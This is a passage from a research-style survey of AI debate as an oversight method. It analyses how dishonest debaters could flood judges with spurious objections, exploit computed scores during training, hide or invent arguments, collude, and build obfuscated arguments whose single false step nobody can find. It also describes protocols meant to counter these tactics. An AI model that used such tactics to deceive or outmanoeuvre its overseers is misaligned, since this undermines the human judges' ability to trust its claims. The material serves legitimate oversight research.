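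Splitting the burden, as criminal courts do for self-defence, would avoid part of this problem. The defender would first have to produce some positive evidence, such as the stress tests. The critic would then have to name a specific way the patch could fail, with enough evidence to make it worth examining. Pointing to the second caller would meet that requirement, but saying "there may be other callers" would not. The defender would then have to persuade the judge that this failure can't happen. If the log and the configuration file still contradicted each other at the end, the judge would reject the patch.

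The split works only if the critic can find the flaw and the defender has enough turns to answer every specific objection.

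## Flooding a debate with spurious arguments

Flooding a debate means adding many weak, irrelevant or repeated arguments to change the outcome. If the defender has to answer every specific objection, the critic can win by writing more objections than the defender has time to answer. Human debaters call one version the Gish gallop, after a creationist known for listing more claims than an opponent could rebut in the time allowed. A language model can write hundreds of objections with very little compute.

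A flood can take several forms:

- *Many attacks*: a long list of different objections, each weak or beside the point.
- *Repetition*: one argument in many wordings.
- *Mutual support*: a debater's own arguments backing one another up.
- *Blanket counter-attacks*: contradicting everything the other side says, so that nothing is settled.

### Floods under all-or-nothing rules

Under grounded semantics, a flood of attacks has to succeed only once. In the full patch debate, a single unanswered attack on r, b or d is enough to reject r, however silly the attack is. Suppose the critic lists 50 spurious objections to r, and a filter removes each one with probability 0.95. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one objection gets through is

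$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

To bring that chance down to 5%, the filter would have to catch about 99.9% of spurious objections. This calculation assumes that the filter's errors are independent. If the 50 objections were close paraphrases, the filter would tend to catch all of them or none, and the risk would be nearer 5% even without a better filter. But a critic with its own copy of the filter could test objections in private and submit one that passes.

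Copies of an argument make no difference under grounded semantics if they have the same attackers and targets as the original. But the system has to find the attacks on each copy. If the critic words argument a in ten ways, b answers all ten, but the graph needs a separate arrow from b to each version. If the system finds each arrow independently with probability 0.9, it finds all ten only 35% of the time. In the other cases, a reworded copy of an objection that the defender has already answered defeats the patch.

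Mutual support has no effect under grounded semantics, which has no support relation, but blanket counter-attacks are very effective there. Suppose the critic adds x, "everything the defender has said is mistaken", and in the graph x attacks each of the defender's three arguments and each of them attacks x. The grounded extension is then empty, as with the log and the configuration file, and if claimants lose ties, the critic wins with one sentence. Under DF-QuAD, with a base score of 0.1 for x, adding x lowers r only from 0.344 to 0.334.

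Under stable semantics, arguments that have nothing to do with the patch can prevent a verdict on it. If a debater adds three statements about football, each attacking the next in a circle, no conflict-free set attacks every argument outside it. There is then no stable set, and so no verdict. Borg and Straßer (2018), in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, study when a system is immune to this, a property they call non-interference. A system has this property if adding information that shares no basic statements with the original information or the conclusion never changes whether the conclusion follows. Grounded and preferred semantics satisfy non-interference if the logic that generates the arguments meets certain conditions.

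Classical logic fails those conditions, because a contradiction implies everything. A critic could assert that today is Tuesday and that it isn't, then derive that the second caller is enabled. Allowing only arguments with consistent premises restores the property. However, non-interference protects only against additions that are irrelevant in the strictest sense, so it doesn't protect against a spurious objection that mentions the patch.

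### Floods under numerical rules

A numerical rule can discount a weak attack, but the discounts don't stop weak attacks from accumulating. Under DF-QuAD, n unanswered attackers of strength s combine to

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

Six attackers of strength 0.1 combine to 0.469 and seven to 0.522, so it takes seven to outweigh a single good objection of strength 0.5. GRASP, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule add the strengths of attackers, so five attackers of strength 0.1 equal one of 0.5 and six outweigh it.

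In the table below, the critic adds unanswered attacks on r to the full patch debate. Each attack has a strength of 0.1 (in GRASP, an attack score of 0.1). Under the three rules that use base scores, r starts with a base score of 0.8 so that its score has room to fall, and the other arguments keep 0.5.

| Attacks added | Grounded | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
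| 0 | Accepted | 0.550 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 1.007 |
| 1 | Rejected | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.755 | 0.949 |
| 10 | Rejected | 0.192 | 0.265 | 0.698 | 0.624 |
| 50 | Rejected | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.641 | 0.247 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, one weak objection defeats the patch under DF-QuAD, because r was only just above the cut-off. Under quadratic energy, it takes four. Under the Euler-based rule, no number is enough, because attacks can never push an argument below the square of its base score, which is 0.64 for the patch. This limit applies to genuine objections as well as spurious ones, so no attacks can defeat a claim whose base score is above about 0.71.

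GRASP has no cut-off, so only the ranking matters. Ten weak attacks make r (0.624) rank below a (0.629), the objection the defender had already answered.

GRASP may receive attack scores much higher than 0.1 for arguments that aren't real rebuttals. In the iDebate test, Misra and colleagues found that real counterpoints scored 0.756 on average, while the other arguments on the page scored 0.382 against the same points. If all the attackers are equally strong, two of these other arguments add up to slightly more than one real counterpoint. Some of them may have really conflicted with the point, however. A flood that weakened every argument equally would also leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Flooding would help a debater only if the models gave higher scores to attacks on the other side, which seems likely.

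Repetition also works under DF-QuAD, even when the other side has answered the repeated argument. With the original base score of 0.5, three copies of a, and b attacking each copy, r's strength falls from 0.344 to 0.162, although grounded semantics still accepts r.

The defender can also flood the debate. Four supporting arguments of strength 0.1 raise r from 0.344 to 0.516, and the patch passes. The effect is larger when the supporters also support one another. Five such arguments that support only r raise it to 0.549, but if each also supports all the later ones, they raise it to 0.825, because DF-QuAD counts an argument again through every argument it supports. If two arguments with base scores of 0.1 support each other, repeated calculation raises both to 0.19, then 0.271, and eventually 1, the maximum strength.

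ArgLLM, ARGORA and Qnt-Arg avoid this last problem by restricting the graph to a tree. Five arguments of strength 0.1 then give the claim a combined support of 0.41, no matter how a debater arranges them. But each argument in a tree can support or attack only one other, so the defender cannot answer 50 bad objections with one reply.

Website owners have long used link farms, groups of pages that link to one another, to raise their PageRank. Bricman and colleagues describe a similar effect as a feature of ArgRank, in which arguments that support each other and attack outsiders end up in good standing. They wanted a measure of coherence because without one, they point out, an opponent could win by simply contradicting whatever the other side said.

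In the full patch debate, ArgRank puts the defender ahead by 0.53 to 0.47. Suppose the critic adds statements that agree fully with a, c and one another, and have no bearing on anything the defender said. One such statement puts the critic ahead by 0.52 to 0.48, and five make it 0.59 to 0.41. Even five statements unrelated to anything else in the debate would give the critic a lead of 0.51 to 0.49. These additions rate above average because nobody attacks them, and they soon make up most of the critic's average. Counting only each party's latest few statements lets a debater push its own refuted arguments out of the count by saying something new.

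### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how much each side can say, which helps a good deal under ArgRank. Suppose the critic in the patch debate has one statement left after b. If it restates a, and b contradicts both versions, the two sides tie. If it makes the new objection c, it leads by 0.54 to 0.46. With equal turns, a rebuttal is therefore more effective than repetition in this case. A limit doesn't help under grounded semantics, where one unanswered statement is enough to decide the debate.

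Strict limits on the number of arguments can also make a debater who is right lose. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) gives an example, adapted here to software. A critic raises two objections to a patch, and the defender answers each with a fact from the same configuration file. The critic then shows that the file is out of date, which defeats both answers. The defender has another good answer to each objection, but it loses if it may make only one argument per turn.

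Qnt-Arg limits the size of the graph rather than the speakers, so 50 objections produce no more nodes than one. The model that writes the summary has to find the one that matters among the 50.

Jin and colleagues gave ARGORA a filter against repetition because near-duplicates push strengths towards their limits and make it harder to tell which argument decided the result. The filter computes a numerical similarity between each new statement and those already at the level above, and rejects the new one if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. It then compares the remaining statements attached to the same parent and drops any that are too similar to ones it has kept. If the first check rejects every candidate, the filter keeps the least similar one, so a flood made up only of repeats can still add an argument.

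A filter that removes similarly worded arguments can discard distinct points and keep repeated ones. "The second caller sets no limit" and "the third caller sets no limit" describe two different bugs in nearly identical words, so the filter could easily discard one. A rebuttal may also look like a duplicate, because it often repeats the words of its target with a "not" added. A single objection could pass twice if it is phrased once in terms of buffers and once in terms of user names. In a debate with turns, a dishonest debater might even make a weak version of its opponent's best argument first, so that the filter rejects the good version as a repeat. ARGORA's experts have no reason to try this, but opponents in a zero-sum debate would.

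Low base scores increase the number of arguments a flood needs, but they don't prevent it. Fourteen arguments at 0.05, the score that MArgE gave to hallucinated ones, would outweigh an objection of strength 0.5. At 0.01, it would take 69. Discarding everything below 0.2 doesn't prevent flooding either, because a flooder can aim for 0.2, where four arguments are enough.

If DF-QuAD and GRASP counted only the strongest attack on each argument, the number of attacks would no longer affect their scores, but independent pieces of evidence would no longer add up either. On the small artificial graphs that Misra and colleagues built, a rule that used only the strongest attack broke 29.0% of the required rankings, compared with 22.8% for a rule that used the total. Neither rule took defence into account.

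A relevance test removes arguments that don't bear on the dispute. A program can do part of this by deleting every argument that has no path of arrows to the claim. That would remove the football statements but not the spurious objections, because the flooder wrote the objections to look like attacks on r and the system drew arrows from them to r.

Penalties change the incentives. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and each objection that fails costs the critic L. An objection with a probability q of succeeding is worth making only if

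$$q > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The spurious objections in the filter example each had a 5% chance of succeeding, so a penalty of about 0.053 for failure makes even the first one unprofitable, and each further one is worth less. A critic can still profit from any honest objection with a better than 5% chance. On these numbers, a small penalty looks like the least burdensome defence. However, it needs a fair test of failure, and defeat in the graph is a poor one. In the patch debate, c was defeated, but it was a reasonable objection that drew out the information about the production configuration. Penalising the critic for it would discourage the questions that make debate useful. Under grounded semantics, the last speaker would also decide who is penalised.

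Almost all of these defences depend on a model's judgement at some point:

| Defence | What a model has to judge |
|---|---|
| Limit on the number or length of statements | Nothing |
| Graph of fixed size | Which points should represent a speaker |
| Similarity filter | Whether two statements make the same point |
| Base scores | How strong each argument is |
| Relevance test | Whether an argument bears on its target |
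| Penalty for failed arguments | Which arguments failed, or which attacks defeated them |

### What theory says about strategic debaters

Before language models could argue, researchers were already studying debaters who choose their arguments to gain an advantage. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes two basic manipulations in a Dung framework: adding arguments, and hiding arguments to break a chain of defeats.

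Rahwan and Larson's *Mechanism design for abstract argumentation* (2008) deals with hiding arguments. Mechanism design is the study of rules that make honesty the best policy for self-interested people. Each participant privately holds a set of arguments and chooses which to reveal, and grounded semantics then determines which of the revealed arguments are accepted. This rule is *strategy-proof* if revealing the whole set is best for each participant, whatever the others do. Rahwan and Larson prove that the rule is strategy-proof if each participant wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible and no argument in a participant's set attacks another in that set, directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks.

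The patch debate shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the critic knows a, c and a third argument, d, that production disables the second caller. Argument d attacks c directly and a indirectly, through a chain of three attacks. If the critic reveals everything, d is its only accepted argument. If it hides d, both a and c are accepted and r is rejected.

This situation is normal in AI debate, because two copies of one model know roughly the same things, so each side has the other's best arguments as well as its own. The preference condition also fits AI debate poorly, because a debater in a zero-sum game will sacrifice ten arguments to win the one in dispute. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover invented arguments, so the result holds only if something outside the rule stops participants from inventing them.

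Maher proves that, in his debate game, playing more arguments than a turn requires never helps, which seems at first to contradict the points above about floods. A proponent and an opponent take turns adding any number of arguments from their private sets. A player loses if it can't achieve its aim by the end of its turn (the proponent's aim is to get one particular argument accepted). A move is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would also have achieved the aim. For every non-minimal move, there is a minimal one that does at least as well, whatever happens later. This is because a player can still use the extra arguments later, and playing them early reveals information and may hinder the player's own aim.

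The theorem assumes that every attack is real, not the product of a confused or deceived model. It also assumes that players can keep answering until they run out of arguments. Real debates have turn limits, and a flood works by using up the available turns. The result also would not carry over to a rule such as DF-QuAD, where every extra attack lowers the score.

Even so, it suggests a useful rule that every move must be minimal. If each of 50 objections defeats r on its own, a minimal move contains only one of them, and the critic must wait for the defender to answer it before trying the next. The rule doesn't disadvantage an honest player in Maher's game, but it still needs a limit on the number of objections. Under grounded semantics, checking that a move is minimal can also take impractically long in the worst case, though not for a handful of arguments. The rule must not require the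 *fewest* arguments possible, because one argument that answers two objections may be easier to refute than two separate answers.

Maher is interested in collusion, where one player secretly agrees to lose. A redundant argument is a convenient way to do this. In one of his examples, the opponent adds a pointless second attack that undermines a reply it will need later, and so loses a game it could have won. Requiring minimal moves prevents this. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, it also makes disguising collusion computationally harder than playing honestly. This result concerns the worst case as debates grow, so it offers no protection in a debate of five arguments. No rule can exclude collusion altogether, because a player who is permitted both a winning move and a losing move can always choose the losing one. This limitation matters to developers who have two copies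 of a model debate each other.

*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) models debates in which participants can announce false attacks as well as false arguments. It criticises earlier work on detecting deception for assuming that everyone sees every attack between the arguments they know. A debater can use a false attack to cover up a contradiction. Suppose it has made a claim it knows to be untenable, and later needs to make a second claim that refutes the first. If it announces that the first claim also attacks the second, the two look like rival possibilities, and the debater appears to have honestly changed its mind rather than lied.

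Their remedy is to rank known facts above other arguments and to reverse any attack by a weaker argument on a known fact. Their example is the party game Mafia, in which a killer pretends to be the detective. The real detective knows who the killer is, so they can expose the lie by reversing the attacks on that fact. A civilian knows only their own role and has no attacks to reverse, so the killer's story remains as acceptable as the detective's. A weak judge in an AI debate is in the same position as the civilian.

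### Training debaters against a computed score

The floods described so far were deliberate, but a debater can also learn to flood debates during training. DebateGPT, which Bricman and colleagues trained against ArgRank, is the clearest example of a debater whose reward came from a computed verdict.

For each round of training, they generated debates with a random number of parties, turns and neutral "facts", which enter the graph without belonging to any party. The facts were generated text too, so the debaters could agree on them, but they weren't guaranteed to be true. The parties' aims also varied, so that one party might be rewarded for another's success. A single model wrote every side. ArgRank rated the parties, a few simple checks set the reward to zero for badly formed text, and training made high-scoring utterances more likely. The updated model then generated a new batch of debates.

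Bricman and colleagues expected the resulting system to argue like a lawyer for whichever party it was playing. They also expected it to seek out well-supported statements and build on them, which they compared to organisations acquiring websites with many incoming links. They foresaw the equivalent of a link farm but didn't test for one.

Their tests give little reason to think the score was worth maximising. They had ChatGPT write 35 two-party debates, and three team members judged each one by majority vote. ArgRank agreed with the human verdict 54% of the time, which is about chance. A second method, in which people encoded the debates by hand in ASPIC+ and then applied grounded semantics, agreed 80% of the time. ASPIC+ is a formal system that represents the premises and inferences inside each argument. The comparison favours the second method, because the people who encoded the debates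 also decided which premises and rules should take priority when arguments conflicted.

The natural language inference models behind ArgRank's arrows were one weak point. Bricman and colleagues gave them 100 valid inferences ("if the dog detects an intruder, it barks; it does not bark; so it has not detected one") and 100 fallacies that looked similar ("it has not detected an intruder, so it does not bark"). They measured how well each model's scores separated the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest about 0.48. When they recombined the parts into valid but odd inferences, such as a guard dog that barks only when there is no intruder, all the models scored near chance. The models' scores seem to have depended on whether a statement sounded sensible rather than whether it followed. Even the largest model had only 304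 million parameters, and today's language models would do far better on this test.

Training had a modest effect at most. The final DebateGPT beat the untrained model in 59% of 64 debates, and two equally good models would produce a result at least that high about one time in twelve. In a separate tournament between four untrained models from the GPT-2 family, the largest did best and the smallest worst, and the largest had an estimated 94% chance of beating the smallest. ArgRank scores therefore depend on something that improves with model size, which might be reasoning or only fluency.

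A fixed rule has advantages as a training target. Developers can work out its weaknesses on paper before training starts, as with the seven weak attackers under DF-QuAD, and can rerun old debates after changing it. A model judge's weaknesses are usually discovered only after a debater has exploited them. But a fixed rule doesn't change during training, so the debater is rewarded every time it exploits a hole that the designers missed. DebateGPT's reward also depended on the model that supplied the arrows, so training rewarded any wording that this model mistook for support.

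### How holistic judges respond to volume

Holistic judges are vulnerable too, at least to length. Wordier speeches seemed to sway people in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and longer critiques swayed the model judge used by Kenton and colleagues. However, a judge who is impressed by one long speech may not be impressed by 50 separate objections.

Misra and colleagues found that when models ranked arguments directly, an argument's rank had almost no correlation with the total attack on it (−0.01 in pools and 0.07 in debates). Under GRASP the correlation was about −0.96. This suggests that an argument doesn't fall in a direct ranking just because many others attack it, which should make a holistic judge harder to flood with attacks. But the low correlation could equally mean that the judges were ignoring good objections. The debates all had a fixed number of arguments, so the experiment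 didn't test flooding.

A sensible person who reads 50 objections from one debater and finds 49 of them absurd will probably trust the remaining one less. None of the semantics discussed here can make this adjustment, because they score arguments without tracking who made the absurd ones. But the person may also stop reading at the twentieth objection and miss the one that was right.

A direct comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could take debates with known answers, give the losing side 5, 20 or 50 spurious objections, and count how often each kind of judge changes its verdict. In some of the debates, they should also hide one sound objection among the spurious ones, because otherwise a judge that ignores all the added objections would get a perfect score.

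## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find

Researchers call a long argument obfuscated if every step looks sound, at least one is false, and nobody can tell which. A dishonest debater can use a single such argument to hide an error, even from an opponent who knows that the conclusion is wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how the problem arose when people debated physics questions before a human judge. Their team wrote rules against several dishonest tactics. When debaters were evasive, the team made them list their claims separately and continued the debate on one claim at a time. When debaters kept their statements vague and chose a meaning later, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. (With human players, a teammate stood in for the copy.)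 They found no rule that stopped obfuscation, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use it on every physics question they had been studying.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is not prime, which doesn't require finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because factoring is a famously hard problem and the honest debater can say so.

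They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, pick a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and assert both A and A → F. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is. Then pick another such statement, B, and replace A with two further claims:

$$B \rightarrow A, \qquad (B \rightarrow A) \rightarrow A$$

Doing the same to A → F with a third statement leaves four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so ten rounds give 1,024 claims, only one of them false. The opponent can then do no better than guess at random, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it.

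The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says contains a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments, each of which already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

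The evidence comes from a small group of people and a few physics problems, and the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving thinks later experiments on supervising AI systems have been too underpowered to detect the problem. How often AI debaters would obfuscate is therefore still unknown.

### What an argument graph adds

Someone might hope that an argument graph would expose the error, for these reasons:

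1. A bad step can go unnoticed in prose, but a graph gives every step its own node.
2. An objection has to attack a particular node, so the dispute narrows to one step.
3. The arrows record which claims depend on which, so if a step falls, the conclusion falls with it.
4. A false step anywhere in the argument will therefore defeat the conclusion.

The first three points are roughly right if the system extracts the graph correctly. But the third describes what happens after someone has successfully attacked a step, and the fourth doesn't follow from it. A semantics counts only the attacks in the graph. If the opponent can't find the error, nothing attacks the false step, and grounded semantics accepts it along with the conclusion. The argument is also structurally sufficient, since it has no attackers to answer.

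Barnes and Christiano's debates already tested this hope. Their debaters laid out explicit trees of claims and narrowed each dispute to a single branch, but obfuscation still worked.

### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose the patch is safe only if each of 100 callers limits its input, and checking any one caller takes long analysis. The defender asserts all 100 claims, and each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that the patch is safe is then

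$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In a QBAF, the natural way to draw this is as 100 arguments supporting the claim. With a base score of 0.5 for the claim and 0.99 for each supporter, the numerical rules go the other way:

| Number of steps | Probability that all are true | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.747 |
| 10 | 0.904 | Above 0.9999 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.366 | Above 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |

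Each additional step raises the score, even though it gives the defender another chance to be wrong. Arranging the steps in a chain, with each one supporting the next, doesn't fix this, because support never lowers an argument's strength.

The reason is that DF-QuAD combines supporters with the formula 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯, which is also the probability that *at least one* of several independent statements is true. That makes sense for what argumentation theorists call convergent premises, each of which supports the conclusion by itself, such as a week of stress tests and a separate code review. But the 100 callers are linked premises, which support the conclusion only together.

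Structured frameworks can represent the link. In ASPIC+, the premises sit inside a single argument, so defeating any one of them defeats the whole argument. Carneades likewise counts an argument only if all its premises hold. But neither framework makes doubt accumulate. Designers who use ASPIC+ usually rank arguments by their weakest link or last inference, so an argument with 100 steps at 0.99 ranks as high as one with a single step at 0.99. In Carneades, each premise either meets its standard or doesn't, and once it does, any remaining doubt about it doesn't affect the conclusion.

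DF-QuAD can do the multiplication if the designer draws the graph differently, with a base score of 1 for the claim and 100 attackers of the form "this caller does not limit its input", each with a strength of 0.01. Because the claim has no supporters, the formula multiplies its base score by (1 − 0.01) once for each attacker, and the claim ends at about 0.37.

This repair requires very precise scores. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each step is 95% likely, the conclusion is less than 1% likely. A language model that rates arguments on a seven-point verbal scale, as MArgE's does, can't make such distinctions.

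A more basic difficulty is that the steps may not be independent. If $p_i$ is the probability that step i is true, those probabilities alone only establish that

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If an argument has 100 steps, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability of its conclusion can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. It is 0 for an obfuscated argument with exactly one false step, because the steps can't all be true. For an honest argument whose steps are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. Both arguments can have the same graph and the same base scores, so any rule that uses only those inputs must give them the same verdict.

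Barnes and Christiano's debate rules let a debater express the difference by stating how likely each claim is *given that the earlier ones are true*. For an argument with one false step among 100, the honest opponent would give the first step 99/100, the second 98/99, and so on down to 0 for the last, so the product is 0. An ordinary QBAF cannot represent these conditional probabilities. Even with them, the judge would still have to decide whom to believe, because a dishonest opponent could attack an honest argument with the same numbers.

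### Attacking the argument as a whole

The opponent could instead make one general attack, w, claiming that some step in the argument is wrong. Under grounded semantics, w defeats the conclusion if nobody answers it. If the defender denies w, the outcome depends on the rule for ties. Depending on that rule, either any long argument would fail whenever an opponent chose to doubt it, or obfuscated arguments would succeed.

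Under DF-QuAD, the result depends on the base score of w. If the conclusion has a base score of 1, it ends at 0.99 when w is set to 0.01 and at 0.1 when w is set to 0.9. Whoever chooses w's base score in effect judges the debate, and in current systems a language model would choose it after reading the argument.

A general attack is more useful when the opponent has separate evidence that the conclusion is false. In the patch debate, a crash report showing overlong input in the function would prove that some caller sets no limit, even if nobody could say which. The graph can record the report as support for w, and the debaters can then argue about whether the report is genuine. But a dishonest debater can attack an honest argument in the same way, by offering a long obfuscated argument for the opposite conclusion as the separate evidence.

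In the discussion below Barnes and Christiano's report, one reader suggested that the debaters could argue about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may have only a feeling, from solving many similar problems, that one approach gets messy and another stays clean. Such a feeling can be reliable but hard to defend to a judge who lacks that experience.

### Writing out every step

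Debate theorists have tried to solve the problem by changing the rules of debate. The doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in effect forbid summaries. One debater writes out the whole computation behind its answer in steps small enough for a person to check. The other debater follows along and may stop at any step it believes is wrong. The judge then consults human judgement about that step alone.

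If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The guarantee holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a model drafted a long contract, for example, a human rater would need to see only a fixed number of its sentences.

Obfuscation fails here because a debater can't assert "there is no factor below X" in one step. The debater would have to write out the search for factors, which is far too long for any computer in the case of RSA-2048. The honest opponent only has to check each step as it appears.

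People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so there is also a version for noisy judgements, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes. At each step, the first debater states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Both debaters contribute to a random number that determines the bit, so neither controls it. If the second debater objects to the probability, the judge samples that step repeatedly and compares the average with the first debater's figure. This version requires that small changes in the human judgements have a limited effect on the final answer, and a constant K measures how large that effect can be. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it grows with K² and is already in the millions when K is 1.

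Holland and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the verdict. A debater can misstate each probability by an amount too small to lose the debate and use the pattern of errors to convey information unrelated to the question. The total amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The protocol's main drawback is the amount of writing it requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, a version that people can judge may be too long for the system to produce. The defender of the patch would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

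### Putting a probability on the doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow summaries again but no longer ask the opponent to find the error. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
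3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses if she gets the direction wrong. Each round before the last compares the probability Bob gave a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. The last round compares his estimate with human judgement. The rewards grow from round to round, so catching an error in a late round makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

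Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gets almost no reward, and Bob has rejected her whole argument without having to find the mistake. An honest Alice who knows the answers can see where Bob is too pessimistic, and she gets a reward for pointing it out.

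The theorem depends on two conditions. Alice must be able to answer the subclaims that she introduces, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who meets both conditions can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost all questions. Against any Alice, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can hold her average payoff to

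$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Honesty therefore pays if training finds strategies like these.

Bob's computation is "comparable" only up to a large factor, because its bound contains $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims. That factor is about a billion when q is 10, so each step can have only a few subclaims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

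The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

### How fragile an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice states her subclaims and an answer to each. Bob doesn't have to know which answers are false. If he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with weights he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there.

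Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers on a topic support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted must be wrong, so a random check has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single wrong paper reverses the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of the chance that one well-chosen random check is guaranteed to have. For 100 subclaims, it varies greatly with how the conclusion depends on them:

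| The conclusion holds if | Alice says that | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one check finds a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one subclaim is true | All are true | 1 | Certain |
| Most subclaims are true | Two-thirds are true | About 4 | At least about 1 in 4 |
| All subclaims are true | All are true | 100 | At least 1 in 100 |

DF-QuAD's formula for supporters belongs in the first row, the most robust case possible, and obfuscated arguments belong in the last. To have a 95% chance of finding the only error among 100 linked steps, Bob would have to check 95 of them, compared with about 11 random checks in the two-thirds example.

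With d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so the debate has to run many times. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the earlier one, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit for judges who can consult human judgement about m of the claims at the ends of an argument's branches. If every step in the argument has sensitivity ρ or more, then for any such judge there is a false version of the argument that the judge accepts at most $m/\rho^d$ less often than the true one. For two levels (d = 2) of 100 linked steps, $\rho^d$ is 10,000, which is the number of claims at the ends of the branches. A semantics uses no human judgement about those claims, so m is 0 and the difference is 0. The proof assumes that the protocol can only query human judgement as a black box.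 The limit supports Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

The limit is a problem for the patch, because one careless caller out of 100 is enough to make it unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could rely on test coverage instead, with enough tests that no single one matters much. That seems reasonable for ordinary bugs, but an attacker looking for a security flaw may use the one path that no test covers. They also suggest leaving exact claims to machine-checked proofs and reserving debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

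All three protocols send some step to a human judge, whereas a semantics never does. Prover-estimator debate also lets the opponent express doubt about a whole argument, and Li and colleagues' protocol tests how fragile the argument is. That test could be adapted to argument graphs. If each group of supporting arrows were labelled to show whether the conclusion needs all of them, most of them or just one, a program could calculate ρ and send fragile arguments back to the debater. None of the systems described earlier does this.

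### Obfuscation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for systems trained by debate, and this outline became part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. One requirement is that there are no obfuscated arguments. The others are debate itself, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough, meaning that the model isn't passing up better-rewarded behaviour. Together, these are supposed to make the training signal reward the right behaviour. Continued training during use is then supposed to make the model follow that signal well enough for low-stakes settings.

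The sketch relied on a debate protocol, not yet public, that Buhl and colleagues believed would avoid obfuscation. A developer who replaced the judge with grounded semantics would need another way to avoid it, because a conclusion is still accepted if nobody finds the error in the argument for it.

The theorems also don't cover free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary speeches and don't have to follow rules for dividing up a claim. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of debate. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters obfuscate in free-form exchanges too, but found it harder to tell how much the obfuscation helped, because a dishonest debater there can also be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent.

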